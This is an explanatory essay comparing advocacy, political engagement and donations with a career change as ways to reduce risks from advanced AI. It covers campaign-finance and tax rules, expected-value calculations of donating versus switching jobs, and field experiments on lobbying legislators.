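# Advocacy, political engagement and donations as alternatives to a career change in reducing risks from advanced AI

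## What people can do about AI risk without changing jobs

Advocacy, political engagement and donations are the main ways people outside the AI field try to lower the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Someone with an unrelated job can give money to a research group, write to a member of Congress, knock on doors for a candidate, march, or vote with AI in mind. Most published advice ranks these below a career change, which means leaving one's current work for a full-time job in AI safety research, policy or advocacy.

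*AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names the severe risks at issue here, including AI systems taking over from humans, authoritarian rule made possible by AI, and a deadly engineered pandemic. Few people have direct power over these risks, and everyone else has to work through those who do. AI developers decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Legislatures can pass laws that bind the developers, and regulators and law officers can enforce the rules. When OpenAI tried to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, for example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated and imposed legal safeguards. Funders influence which research and advocacy groups can afford to hire.

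### Why career change became the standard advice

In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. In July 2026 it also stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), its job board manager argued that AI that transforms society could plausibly arrive within five years, that too few people are working on making it go well, and that experienced staff would therefore do more good there than elsewhere. The manager called this an "all-hands-on-deck situation". For people who feel unsuited to AI work, the manager added that every cause needs operations, strategy and communications, so a person's fit for a role seldom depends on the cause.

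Advice to change jobs helps a finance manager who is free to move, but it is much less useful to someone who cares for a parent, lives far from the few cities with relevant jobs, lacks the right visa, or cannot take a pay cut. Others cannot switch because of their age or training.

Some people apply for AI safety work and are turned down. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to one well-known AI safety research fellowship for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. The policy and strategy track had 445 applicants and made 17 offers, though people could choose more than one track. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post, and one candidate went through eight stages over eight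 months for a job managing a small team. In-person work tests lasting several days were hard for people with visa problems or jobs to keep. Employers also complained, for example about candidates with impressive résumés who did poorly in work trials. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated applicants may be overrepresented.

Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, is more hopeful. He told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that people with no AI background can get into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months. Some surely do, but given the numbers above, it would be unwise to resign before finding such a role.

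### The routes and what they cost

Three organisations publish advice for people who stay in their current jobs: 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project and PauseAI. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which humanity is extinct by 2030. It lists its suggestions in *What you can do about AI 2027*. PauseAI, a volunteer movement for a worldwide pause in AI development, lists its own in *Take action*. The table orders the options roughly from least to most demanding.

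| Route | Cost to the person | 80,000 Hours | AI Futures Project | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | An hour or so per election | No | No | No |
| Talking and posting about AI | Spare minutes | Yes, one of Todd's top three | Yes, in public and in private | Yes, with flyers, videos and memes |
| Contacting lawmakers | Minutes for an email, hours for a meeting | Only under Todd's "build political will" | No | Yes, with an email-writing tool |
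| Protesting | A day, plus travel | As a tactic that professional advocates organise | Only as "organized public advocacy" | Yes, join one or start one |
| Volunteering | Evenings and weekends | Yes: phone banks, canvassing, office support | College AI safety clubs | Yes: local groups and online projects |
| Donating to research or advocacy groups | Any sum | Yes, one of Todd's top three | Yes | Yes, to PauseAI |
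| Giving to candidates and committees | Up to the legal limit | No | No | No |

The most committed form of donating is earning to give, which means keeping or choosing a job for its pay in order to donate part of the income. Donors can calculate how such a gift compares with the cost of funding a new career.

None of the lists mentions voting or giving to a candidate, which is odd because 80,000 Hours suggests volunteering for an election campaign. The lists differ more sharply in their priorities. The AI Futures Project puts professional work first and treats the other options as alternatives or additions to it. 80,000 Hours presents part-time volunteering largely as a way to build skills for an eventual advocacy job. PauseAI puts advocacy first. It tells most newcomers to alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) to consider switching to advocacy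 because, it argues, without a pause there is no time for a research career to produce useful results.

They also disagree about tone. PauseAI wants its supporters to speak boldly, leave out caveats unless someone asks, and publish before the work is polished. 80,000 Hours warns that legislators and their staff have little time, so one badly run meeting can lose other groups their access. Neither offers a test of its view. PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" but gives no figures. All three organisations also have a stake in what readers decide, since 80,000 Hours exists to guide people's careers and the other two ask readers to donate to them.

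### From one person's action to lower risk

All of these routes depend on a chain of effects, and the political ones share the same chain:

action → response of lawmakers or voters → policy → conduct of AI developers → risk

A Californian who phoned her state senator in 2025 to support SB-53, the state's AI safety bill, could have reduced risk only if her call made the senator's support a little firmer and the bill became law. The governor had already vetoed SB-1047, an earlier and more ambitious bill. SB-53 became law after its author limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. Those companies must publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. A developer might respond by testing its models more carefully, or it might publish a document and carry on as before, which would leave the risk unchanged.

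Each link depends on the one before, so their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone campaign raises a bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, that the law has an even chance of changing what developers do, and that the change would cut the probability of a permanent catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction in that probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005 percentage points, and it would be zero if any of the three numbers were zero. Whether a reduction of 0.0005 percentage points is a lot depends on how many hours the callers spent and how bad the catastrophe would be.

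The first link has the best evidence because it happens often. Researchers can randomly choose some legislators' offices to receive calls and compare them with offices that receive none. Even an anecdote can be fairly direct evidence for this link. A PauseAI volunteer with an unrelated day job commented under the AI Futures Project list that their representative's office said repeated calls and emails had made it more aware of AI risk. However, the volunteer is a committed campaigner, and the comment is not evidence of how the representative voted.

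The evidence is weaker for the later steps. A given law passes once, with many groups pushing for it at the same time. As 80,000 Hours concedes, several of them may claim partial credit, but none can be sure it made the difference. The evidence is weakest on whether such laws reduce the risk of an AI takeover. No takeovers have happened, so nobody can compare how often they occur under strict and lax rules. We have to rely on argument, analogy with other technologies, and expert judgement.

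A donation to a research group can affect what developers know how to do without going through lawmakers. Todd gave Qureshi the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, so donations help only as fast as it can use them to hire. Consumer boycotts such as QuitGPT pressure a developer directly. 80,000 Hours regards this kind of corporate campaigning as less developed than legislative work.

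### Contribution limits, disclosure and tax

In the 2025–26 cycle, US law let a person give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) page *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so one donor could give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. That cycle closed on November 3, 2026, and the FEC adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so anyone planning to give in 2027 will need to check the new limit.

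An individual could also give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which passes money on to candidates, and up to $44,300 a year to a national party committee. There was no limit on donations to super PACs, which may spend any amount on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate.

Only citizens and permanent residents ("green card" holders) may give to campaigns, so people in the United States on work or student visas may not. According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017), they may still volunteer unpaid for a campaign, speak at its events and ask others to contribute, as long as they take no part in running it. They may also spend money to argue about an issue, provided they do not urge a vote for or against a candidate. Campaigns may not accept money from corporations, incorporated charities or federal contractors, so the owner of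 an incorporated shop has to give from a personal account. Nobody may give in another person's name (FEC, *Who can and can't contribute*).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Political Campaign Contributions and Congress*, a candidate's committee must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a calendar year. These records are public, which may matter to a donor who later wants a government job.

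The US tax treatment of a donation depends on who receives it. Donors who qualify can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation, the ordinary type of charity, but these charities may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible, and neither are gifts to candidates, parties or PACs. Giving a dollar to research therefore often costs the donor less after tax than giving a dollar to lobbying.

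In Britain, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 capped what parties spend before a general election, but not what an eligible individual may give them. An individual who gives a party more than £500 must be on a UK electoral register, and the Electoral Commission publishes the larger gifts. Through Gift Aid, a charity can reclaim 25p in tax on each pound that a taxpayer gives, while party donations earn no income tax relief.

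### Disagreement over what to ask for

People who use these routes want different policies. PauseAI wants governments to agree on a global pause, and directs supporters to petitions for an international treaty and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A larger group of organisations seeks binding safety rules for companies that continue to develop AI. SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act are mild examples of such rules. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, is stronger because it would require developers to submit new models for testing before release. The AI Futures Project's position is between a pause and these rules, since it supports slowing development if safety requires it.

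A third camp wants light federal rules that leave room for innovation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The industry argues that fifty sets of state rules are expensive, especially for small firms. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made this point at a December debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

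The camps disagree over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter, and party does not reliably predict which side someone takes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee passed it without dissent. The Republican White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the majority leader of the state Senate, where the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

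For someone calling a legislator about a bill, its wording can matter more than its title. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the US House in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, the bill's Democratic sponsor published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A caller who wanted strong safety rules could reasonably have opposed the bill in July and supported it in December.

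## Calculations that compare giving money with changing career

A software engineer who could either move into AI policy or stay in her job and donate part of her salary can compare the two options in dollars. The usual method is to estimate how much an AI safety organisation would pay to have her rather than the next-best candidate, and then check whether she could donate more than that.

Only people who could do either need to compare giving money with changing career. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, an essay about giving to protect the long-run future, notes that most donors are not choosing between a gift and a career. A nurse who will remain a nurse should compare a $500 gift with whatever else she would do with the $500.

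All the calculations below compare inputs (staff and money). They assume that an extra researcher or policy specialist eventually lowers the risk from AI. They do not test whether a person's action changes policy or developers' conduct, or whether such changes reduce the risk.

### The formula

The comparison needs five quantities:

- V is the value of the person's work in the new role, over and above what the organisation pays for it.
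- R is the same value for whoever would otherwise have had the role. If the post would have stayed empty, R is zero.
- p is the person's chance of getting the role.
- D is what the person would donate by staying put for as long as the role would have lasted, minus anything they would still give from the new salary.
- m is the good that a donated dollar does, compared with a dollar in the hands of the organisation that is hiring. For a gift to that same organisation, m is 1.

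Changing career does more good when

p × (V − R) > m × D

Suppose an applicant has a one-in-four chance of getting a one-year job. After subtracting pay, her work would be worth $200,000 and the runner-up's would be worth $120,000. The expected value of applying is therefore 0.25 × ($200,000 − $120,000) = $20,000. If she would otherwise give $20,000 to the same organisation that year, donating and applying are equally valuable.

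This version assumes that she resigns, and stops donating, before she knows whether anyone will hire her. If she applies while still employed, a rejection leaves her donations intact and costs her only the effort of applying. Call that cost c, measured in donations she gives up. Trying is then worth p × (V − R − m × D) − c, which is positive when

V − R > m × D + c/p

If the search costs $3,000 and the other numbers stay the same, its expected gain is 0.25 × $60,000 − $3,000 = $12,000. So whether she resigns before or after applying can matter more than her odds of being hired. Low odds are a strong argument against resigning first but a fairly weak one against applying.

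### Replaceability

People who use these calculations call the role of R "replaceability". If a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, and the hospital would otherwise have hired someone who performed 95 of them, the surgeon's counterfactual effect is five lives saved.

80,000 Hours popularised the idea of replaceability but later decided that readers had taken it too far. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) still holds that taking a worthy job can have a counterfactual effect near zero, or below zero if the person hired does it worse than the runner-up would have. But the article gives two reasons why R is often smaller than it looks. Organisations say they struggle to hire, which suggests that their first choice is often much better than their second. 80,000 Hours also expects the runner-up to do useful work somewhere else.

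*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* adds that a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in results. One fundraiser might bring in $1 million where the next best would have brought in $800,000, but a single donor might give $1 million after a good conversation and nothing after a slightly worse one.

I put less weight on the second of the 80,000 Hours reasons in AI safety than in most fields. The runner-up adds something elsewhere only if a suitable post is open, and one organisation in AI safety can draw 670 applications for one job, so there aren't posts for everyone. Most of the disagreement over careers and donations is about whether the number of staff is limited by money or by a shortage of suitable applicants. If money is the limit, one more good applicant improves the quality of the staff without adding to their number, whereas an applicant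 who fills a post that would have stayed empty adds a whole worker.

### Earning to give

In the formula, a larger D favours staying in one's current job, and people who earn to give try to make D large. The basic case for this approach, given in 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, is that some people are better suited to a high-paying job than to a job in the field. Money is also easier to redirect than a career when needs change.

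The standard example is Jeff Kaufman, who worked as a software engineer at Google. 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to earn to give* compares his $250,000 salary, half of which he donated, with the $65,000 salary of a nonprofit chief executive. The article says he could pay for "several" such executives, although the $125,000 he donated would cover slightly less than two. It also warns that this does not show he did more good than he would have at a nonprofit.

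Salary has a disproportionate effect on how much someone can give because living costs do not rise in step with it. Someone who takes home $80,000 and lives on $60,000 can give $20,000. If take-home pay rises by half, to $120,000, and spending stays the same, the possible gift triples. However, D in the formula should be the amount the person will actually give. Many people who could donate $60,000 a year will give $5,000, and for them the case for staying in their current job is much weaker than their salary suggests.

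### Two published prices

To see what a donation buys, we need a price for what a career changer would supply. We can use two figures from late 2025, although neither comes from a study.

Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations, guessed in October 2025 that creating one extra career in AI governance (work on the laws and institutions that control AI) costs $500,000 to $1 million. He called the figure a wild guess and used it for comparison with a donation to a congressional candidate. He was thinking of fellowships that train future government staff, and assumed that a low two-digit percentage of fellows would enter careers they would not otherwise have had.

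At that price, donating $20,000 a year pays for 2–4% of a career annually, or 10–20% over five years. A person considering quitting their job to get into AI governance would do better to donate for those five years if they expect less than a 10% chance of success, and to switch if they expect more than a 20% chance. Giving $60,000 a year raises those thresholds to 30% and 60%.

Replaceability does not affect this version of the comparison if the fellow whom the donor pays for would displace another candidate just as the career changer would. Talent still matters, because Neyman was pricing marginal careers, those of the last people a programme would admit. An experienced civil servant who expects to be twice as useful as such a fellow should therefore halve the thresholds. The donor's later gifts also create careers that begin later, which counts against giving if the important decisions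 about AI are only a few years away.

The other price comes from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets for 2026, one of $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff and one of $5.1 million for 16.02. The larger budget adds 3.09 staff for $1 million more, or about $320,000 per extra staff-year. Because the published totals are rounded to the nearest $100,000, the true figure could be from about $290,000 to $360,000. This cost per staff-year includes events, fellowships and overheads as well as pay.

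A $20,000 gift therefore pays for about 6% of a staff-year, or roughly three weeks of one person's time. Kaufman's $125,000 would pay for less than five months, far less than two chief executives.

Forethought has to find the $320,000 whoever takes the job. It reported a strong pool of applicants and expected that a lack of money might force it to hire fewer of them than it thought best. In that case, one more strong applicant adds only the difference in value between them and the person they displace. The table assumes that a runner-up's staff-year is worth exactly what it costs, and shows how much more valuable than the runner-up a career changer would have to be for the switch to match the donations they give up.

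| Annual donation if they stay | Certain to be hired | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| $20,000 | 6% | 13% | 63% |
| $60,000 | 19% | 38% | 188% |

The last two columns are for someone who resigns before applying. Someone who applies while still employed can use the first column and add the cost of applying.

The first column is quite favourable to switching, since a 6% edge over the runner-up is small and someone whom an employer ranks first may well have it. Switching is very hard to justify in the bottom right-hand corner, because few people are almost three times as valuable as a runner-up who passed the same selection process. The percentages would be lower if Forethought valued a runner-up at more than cost, as it presumably does if it wants to hire them. At twice the cost, all the percentages would halve.

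### What employers have said a hire is worth

Researchers have also asked employers to put a price on V − R directly, instead of using the cost of staff. The best-known answers are from 2024 and are now out of date. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good. They worked on many causes besides AI.

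Survey respondents considered a typical hiring round and estimated how much money the organisation would need to be equally happy with its second choice, or with hiring nobody. For a career changer who would stay for three years and would otherwise have given the employer $20,000 a year ($60,000 in total), the break-even chance is $60,000 divided by the relevant mean estimate.

| What the employer gains | Junior hire | Break-even chance | Senior hire | Break-even chance |
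|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | 68% | $455,278 | 13% |
| First choice instead of an empty post | $272,222 | 22% | $1,450,000 | 4% |

A junior candidate who would displace a decent runner-up needs about a two-in-three chance of getting the job before resigning makes sense, while a senior candidate for a post that would otherwise stay empty needs only a one-in-25 chance. Tripling the donations to $60,000 a year triples these break-even chances. The junior candidate should then keep their current job even with a guaranteed offer, because $180,000 in gifts exceeds $88,737.

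The answers are of limited reliability. They typically ranged over two to three orders of magnitude, so one employer's figure could be hundreds of times another's, and a few large figures raise the means. Some respondents found the questions too hard to understand. An employer with large reserves will name a high figure for almost any hire because extra money is of little use to it, so the figure may depend as much on the employer's finances as on the candidate. A donor who sees such a figure should probably give to another group, where the same money would do more, and that raises m.

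The wording of the question also changed the result a great deal. Earlier surveys valued a junior employee at over $1 million and a senior one at over $7 million, but the question was about losing a current employee for three years, with no adjustment for a replacement. In 2024 Rethink Priorities also asked how much money the wider movement would need to make up for losing a person's whole future contribution. The mean for a junior person was about $2 million, 23 times the value of hiring a first-choice candidate over the second choice. Someone could justify either a career change or earning to give by choosing which of these two figures to cite.

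In the same year, Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog about AI alone. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reported 50 usable replies from people with experience in AI alignment. The median reply implied that one extra technical alignment researcher was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. Alexander rounded this to $100,000, which a commenter who knew the MATS fellowship's costs said was four to five times the price of adding one more place. A place would therefore cost $20,000 to $25,000, far less than Neyman's price for a career, but it also provides much less than a career does. Another commenter replied that the last person admitted is likely to be weaker than the typical fellow, and that most fellows have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning the subject at someone's expense.

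Newer surveys have asked which people are hard to find, without estimating their value in money. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd sent to heads of leading organisations. Respondents had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. One to three years of policy experience was often enough. R is probably low for people who fit one of these descriptions and probably high for a recent graduate who wants to do general research.

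### Whether people or money are scarcer

Funders mostly say that people are scarcer than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When a strong candidate declined an offer, the team often ended up with one fewer grantmaker and the money sat unspent for another year, which is the empty-post case, with R near zero. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that several funders also worried about finding enough people to handle the incoming money.

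Some readers who replied to Muehlhauser were not convinced. Alexander named five organisations he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked how they could be short of money if money was plentiful. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and did not think this showed a shortage of grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that Abramovitch had not counted people who would join the field if they were funded.

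The most useful part of the exchange for a small donor was Muehlhauser's list of reasons why a good group might still have a funding gap. The group may want money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder. It may have found a use for more money since its last grant, or be waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through. In these three cases, a private donor can help without knowing anything the big funder doesn't. The fourth reason is that the extra work might do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. A donor who fills that gap is disagreeing with the professionals.

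*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, argues that 501(c)(4) lobbying, political campaigns and risky new projects are still short of money. Established funders often take three to six months to decide whether to fund good projects. The essay expresses confidence that donors should give sooner rather than later, but less confidence about how much difference giving sooner makes.

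In *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, Nottingham starts from the same expected wealth but reaches a conclusion less favorable to earning to give. Anthropic employees who share these concerns may soon have billions to donate, which could be more than anyone knows how to spend. A young engineer who plans to give most of her money in the 2030s would then be adding to funds that nobody can use.

The two essays are compatible, because both imply that a donated dollar is worth more now than it will be later. If its value falls by 30% a year, five annual gifts of $20,000 are worth about $55,000 in today's terms, not $100,000, and at Neyman's price they buy roughly 6–11% of a career. A career change can lose value in the same way. If direct work also lost 30% of its value each year, someone who needed two years of training would start when a year of that work was worth about half as much as it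 is today.

I think people are scarcer than money for senior, specialist and grantmaking roles, while money is scarcer than people for junior research posts and political work. So a mid-career official with years of policy experience should usually apply for jobs before relying on donations, and a 23-year-old with a well-paid job and no special background has a better case for giving. The evidence is mostly testimony from people with something to gain from the answer. Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote, and Forethought was raising money.

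### Whether to fund advocacy instead of research

The calculations so far have set m to 1, which means the donor gives to the sort of organisation that might have hired them. Some donors argue that people should stop giving to AI safety research and fund advocacy instead, because each dollar achieves several times as much there. If they are right, donations from the same salary would achieve more, which strengthens the case for staying in the current job.

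They reason that research makes AI safer only if developers use it. Companies under competitive pressure may ignore a costly safety technique until a law requires it, and few people are working to get such laws passed. Michael Dickens came to a similar view in a review of the field that Rethink Priorities commissioned. According to "quick estimates" in the report's summary, spending on implementation (getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures) is less than 10% of spending on research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates.

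Tax makes donations to lobbying groups slightly harder to justify. Under the US rules that took effect in 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax. For the same after-tax cost, the donor could give only about $659,000 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, so a dollar of lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to match it. Donors who take the standard deduction save little or nothing either way, so this difference almost disappears for them.

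The 10% figure is not very reliable. Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to measure how much goes to each side, and the line between them is blurred. For instance, PauseAI US campaigns but is a 501(c)(3), so anyone who counts only 501(c)(4) money as advocacy will miss it. Advocates of the switch also compare the AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025, which they put at over $100 million, with $310,000 from the largest safety-focused 501(c)(4), but this compares a whole industry with a single group.

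Even an accurate figure would show only that advocacy is neglected. Concluding that it also has a high value per dollar requires an assumption about diminishing returns. In a common model, the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, so the value of the next dollar is a/S, where S is current spending and a measures how promising the field is. If research gets ten times as much money as advocacy, the next dollar for advocacy does ten times as much good when the two are equally promising, but only the same amount when advocacy is a tenth as promising. Nobody has measured a for either field. Opponents also spend money to defeat lobbying campaigns, and they have much less reason to spend it on undoing research results.

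Advocacy can also do harm. Dickens believes that much past advocacy did, because talk about how important AI would be encouraged people to build it. He thinks this was predictable and that campaigners can avoid it by talking about danger instead of power. But he says that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he does not understand why. The calculation should include the possibility of harm. If a gift has a 60% chance of doing five units of good and a 20% chance of doing ten units of harm, it is worth 3 − 2 = 1 unit on average, the same as a research grant that is certain to do one unit of good.

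The objection I find most interesting is that advocates depend on research for their demands. A law that requires developers to test new models for dangerous abilities needs tests that work, and researchers have to design them. Dickens calls policy research a necessary step, but he replies that enough ideas already exist to start with, that more research has diminishing returns, and that ten or twenty years is probably too long to wait for a consensus. His answer to the worry about locking in a poor law is that legislatures amend laws all the time. He looked briefly at past cases and thought that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though he found examples of the opposite.

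I think he is right that advocacy's dependence on research is not by itself a reason to favour research. If the benefit is roughly the amount of usable research multiplied by the share that developers adopt, the next dollar does the most good when spent on whichever factor is easier to raise, and a low adoption rate may well be easier to raise. The argument fails if the research is not usable yet. Advocates can spend money now on demands that are already worked out, such as incident reporting or whistleblower protection. But if they demanded that developers prove a model will not seek power, they would be asking for something nobody knows how to do.

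So there is a reasonable case for moving some money from research to advocacy, especially for donors who lose no tax deduction and can find a competent group. This evidence does not support a specific multiplier such as five or ten.

### How far guesses can carry the comparison

Small errors in these calculations grow because the inputs are multiplied together. Suppose that a first-choice applicant is worth between $10,000 and $1 million more than the second choice, a narrower range than some of the answers in the 2024 survey, and that the applicant's chance of being hired is between 5% and 50%. The value of trying is then between $500 and $500,000. Giving $20,000 a year for three years comes to $60,000, which is well inside that range, so an applicant with only this information cannot tell which option is better.

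Narrowing the range requires better inputs rather than more calculation. No employer in the surveys had to pay the price it named, and nobody appears to have followed accepted and rejected fellowship applicants for long enough to check Neyman's guess. Fellowships that turn away many near-equal candidates could test it by choosing among the borderline ones at random and comparing the careers of those accepted and rejected a few years later.

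An individual can learn more than the surveys offer with fairly little effort. Applying for a few jobs while still employed replaces a guess about p with real responses. Someone who receives an offer can ask the employer how close the second candidate was, whether the post would otherwise stay empty, and how large a donation would make up for a refusal. The second question is probably the most useful because its answer is a fact about the employer's plans, whereas employers may flatter a candidate they want when answering the others.

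## Field experiments on contacting lawmakers

Field experiments randomly assign which legislators hear from voters, to test how lawmakers respond. Only one of the experiments below concerned AI, and none examined whether a law changed how AI developers behave.

### Emails and calls before a vote

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Its supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators and left the rest alone. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, estimated that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. These legislators received only about three messages each, though three may be a lot in a state with one House member for every 3,500 or so residents.

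*Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners from the US education group 50CAN, describes the sample as New Hampshire's "120 state legislators". The state's House alone has 400 members, so if 120 is right, the experiment covered only part of the legislature.

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested whether phone calls from constituents affected how Michigan legislators voted in 2011 on a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm rang voters, told them about a teenager who had killed himself after an assault by older students, and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The researchers assigned each of the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls spread over two weeks. Legislators in the call groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for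 the bill than those assigned no calls.

Both estimates are imprecise because a state has few legislators. Suppose researchers contact half of n legislators and a share s of all of them vote yes. The standard error of the difference between the two halves is then about

2 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

and the true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. If 80% vote yes, the margin of error is about 13 points for Michigan and about 15 for a sample of 120. On this rough arithmetic, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 25 points in Michigan and from 5 to 35 in New Hampshire. Bergan and Cole narrowed their range by adjusting for party, voting record and other characteristics, and both results were statistically significant.

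Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect also tend to overestimate it. If the true effect in New Hampshire were 5 points, only an estimate above about 15 points, or three times the true effect, would have counted as significant.

The number of calls made no detectable difference in Michigan. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few voters on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. The experiment could also easily have missed a benefit from extra calls, because the margin of error on a comparison between 22 and 65 calls was almost 19 points if the four groups were equal in size.

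Neither experiment measured anything after the vote. Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues studied changes in behaviour in two randomised trials of community organising against under-age drinking, which 50CAN also describes. In the earlier trial, across 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents. Police and alcohol sellers changed their practices, and sellers became less likely to serve young people. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation, alcohol purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points. So organised residents can change how businesses behave, at least when those businesses are local shops that have to get on with their neighbours. AI developers are much harder to watch, and most of their customers live elsewhere.

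### Telling lawmakers about voters and about policy

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether learning their districts' opinions changes how legislators vote. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. The results gave them different information from a phone call, from which a legislator learns that at least one voter cares about a bill.

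This is encouraging only for campaigners whose views are popular. Bergan and Cole's callers had all agreed to support the bill, so they were not a representative sample of the district. A legislator who hears from 20 supporters of a bill and then sees a poll showing that most voters oppose it may well vote with the majority.

Legislators talk to each other, so the information could have spread to the half who were sent nothing and made the effect look too small. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data and at first concluded that the total effect was nearly twice the original estimate. He later found an error in his code and withdrew the conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) because the corrected evidence was too weak.

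Lobbyists had much less success than voters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators. The estimates in the last column of the table are adjusted for differences between bills, with standard errors in brackets.

| Date, lobbyist and sample | Information given | Measure of support | Control group | Lobbied group | Effect in points |
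|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, citizen advocate, 81 legislators | Face-to-face briefings on veterans' bills | Cosponsoring the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016, college lobbyist, 210 legislators | Emailed research sheet on college funding | Supportive tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017, same lobbyist, 206 legislators | The same, by email and post | Supportive tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
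| March 2018, trade association president, 196 legislators | Email with economic forecasts | Supportive tweet | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The citizen advocate is the closest match to a committed AI volunteer. He was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in their offices. His result is consistent with a gain of up to about 3 points in cosponsorship, but not with a gain close to 12. The legislators he met came from all over the state, so he could have been a constituent of very few of them.

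The experiments with tweets are less informative. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, and only some also received the research sheet, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the sheet to the request. In 2018 the association's president did not contact the control group, but nobody in either group tweeted. Since only 96 legislators were lobbied, the true rate of tweeting after lobbying could still have been about 3%.

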